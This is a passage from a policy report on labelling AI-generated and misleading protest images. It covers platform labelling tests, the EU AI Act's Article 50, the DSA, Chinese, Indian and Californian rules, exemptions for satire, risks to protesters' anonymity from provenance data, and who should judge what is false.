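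The payment programme's rules also fall short in practice. TikTok excludes the accounts of governments, politicians and parties from programmes that pay creators, but someone who posts invented marches in support of a politician may have no connection to that politician. Maldita.es points out that TikTok also prohibits selling accounts and using automation to run many of them, and denies payment to accounts that break its rules. The programme operates in only eight countries, but the account holder Maldita.es interviewed said people elsewhere could register an account as if they were in the US. TikTok already forbids most of what this business involves, so stronger enforcement would probably do more than another rule.

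### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Whether an item was labelled also depended on the tool that made it and the device used to upload it.

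Some failures came from companies using different kinds of provenance data. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta AI marks its pictures with an IPTC tag, but Indicator found that it did not seem to add the C2PA record many platforms look for.

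These tests used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, so they probably overstate how well automatic labelling would work against someone who deliberately chose a generator that doesn't. AI Forensics, the organisation behind the hashtag study by Stanusch and colleagues, looked at what people were posting in 2025. About half of the AI content in its TikTok search results had a label. On Instagram the share was 23%, but that was three of only 13 posts.

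Platforms may have improved since March. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that in late May YouTube began automatically labeling AI videos it detects when the uploader has not disclosed them.

Labels have a modest benefit, which shrinks when platforms label only some AI pictures. If an "AI-generated" label reduces belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a platform labels a third of its AI pictures, the average reduction across all its AI pictures is less than 0.05 standard deviations. Any extra trust that people place in the unlabelled pictures would make the average reduction even smaller.

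### The law in December 2026

Most laws on AI pictures require process labels:

| Law | Who has duties | What they must disclose | Does it cover a real picture with a false caption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that supply generators, and organisations and professionals that use them | A machine-readable mark in AI output, and a visible label on deepfakes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | How they assess and reduce risks to society; labelling deepfakes is one possible measure | Yes, but only as part of a wider risk |
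| China's labelling measures | Generators, platforms and people who upload AI content | A visible label and a hidden one in the file | No |
| India's amended IT Rules | Services for making synthetic content, and platforms | A visible label and provenance data; large platforms must also ask uploaders | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers of large generators, and large platforms from January 2027 | A hidden mark and an optional visible one; platforms must show provenance data | No |

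Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), gave generators already on the market in August until 2 December to start marking their output. Anyone who breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The visible label is the duty that matters most to viewers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition can include an event that never happened but plausibly could have, such as an invented march through a real town. The label must be visible without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough. An editor who reviews an AI-written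 article about politics and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label, but this exception does not cover deepfake pictures.

The largest gap is personal use, because the AI Act doesn't require a private individual who makes a fake protest picture and posts it on social media to label it. The duty does apply to people who regularly earn money this way, which should include many of those who make protest videos as a business. It can also apply to people outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover those who foresee that their deepfakes will reach the EU, for example because they post them on the open internet. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret the law differently.

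Article 50 also does not require people who only repost a deepfake, or platforms that only host it, to label it. It therefore would not have covered the people who spread the picture of the robbed couple in Paris without the publisher's label.

The Digital Services Act can apply more widely because the risks it covers don't depend on AI. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes". Large numbers of recycled crowd videos before an election could be such a risk. However, the law does not require platforms to label or remove every misleading picture that is otherwise legal. Maldita.es, which is not a regulator, argues that TikTok is breaching the law by letting accounts systematically make money from false protest videos.

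China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, and India's amended rules followed in February 2026. In California, developers' duties began in August 2026. According to The Washington Post, the state will also require large platforms to make information about a picture's AI origin "conspicuously available". None of these duties would have applied to the 2020 video of burning police cars that people shared in 2025.

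### Satire

A label can spoil a joke that depends on a moment of doubt, and people who make political satire may avoid AI if they fear a fine. The AI Act requires creators of satire and art to disclose a deepfake, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't interfere with the work, such as in the credits of a film. TikTok's rules also allow humour and art.

Deciding what counts as satire is difficult. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines require a work to be "evidently" satirical to qualify for the lighter treatment, so ambiguous cases would not. A picture of President Trump dressed as the pope would probably qualify. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears probably would not, although an official called it a meme, because it looked like an ordinary news photograph. This line seems reasonable, since the pictures it excludes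 are the ones most likely to deceive people.

### Protesters' anonymity

Provenance data can also name a picture's author. For someone photographing a protest under a repressive government, that could lead to arrest.

A disclosure rule does not have to endanger people by identifying them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires people to disclose only that AI made or changed a picture, and the exemption for personal use covers many individual protesters. Photographers can also remove provenance data before they post. But viewers and platforms may come to distrust pictures without it, and then the people with the best reasons for removing it would be the least believed. Platforms could reduce this risk by not treating missing data as evidence that a picture is real or fake.

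AI can also protect the people in a picture. An activist might replace marchers' faces with invented ones so that the police can't identify them. TikTok requires a label when someone replaces a face, and the results of Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the label would make some viewers doubt that a real march took place. A more specific label, such as "faces changed for safety", might avoid this, but their experiment did not test one. Cropping out the faces needs no label but removes part of the scene.

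### Who decides what is false

The most serious objection to harm labels is that they give someone the power to decide what is misleading. Governments are often involved in these disputes themselves, as Iran's was over pictures of its protests. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the video had an AI label. Punishing false reports of a disaster can protect the public, but officials could use the same power against someone who posts an authentic video of a protest they deny happened.

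Process labels, which show whether AI made a picture, largely avoid this problem, because that question is narrower than whether the picture gives a fair idea of a protest. This is a good reason for laws to concentrate on these labels, even though they miss recycled images. Any rule that covers real pictures with false captions needs someone to judge what the caption means and what happened.

Platforms and their users can make that judgement instead of governments. TikTok consults independent fact-checkers and lets users appeal against removals, and X relies on its users' Community Notes. But *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that participants in focus groups on AI labels worried about giving platforms too much power, though most still supported labels.

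US law strictly limits the government's role. A California law, AB 587, required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as disinformation. A federal appeals court found that part of the law unconstitutional, so TikTok left those details out of its 2026 report. AB 587 only required companies to describe their policies, so a law ordering them to label misleading protest pictures would probably be even harder to defend in court.
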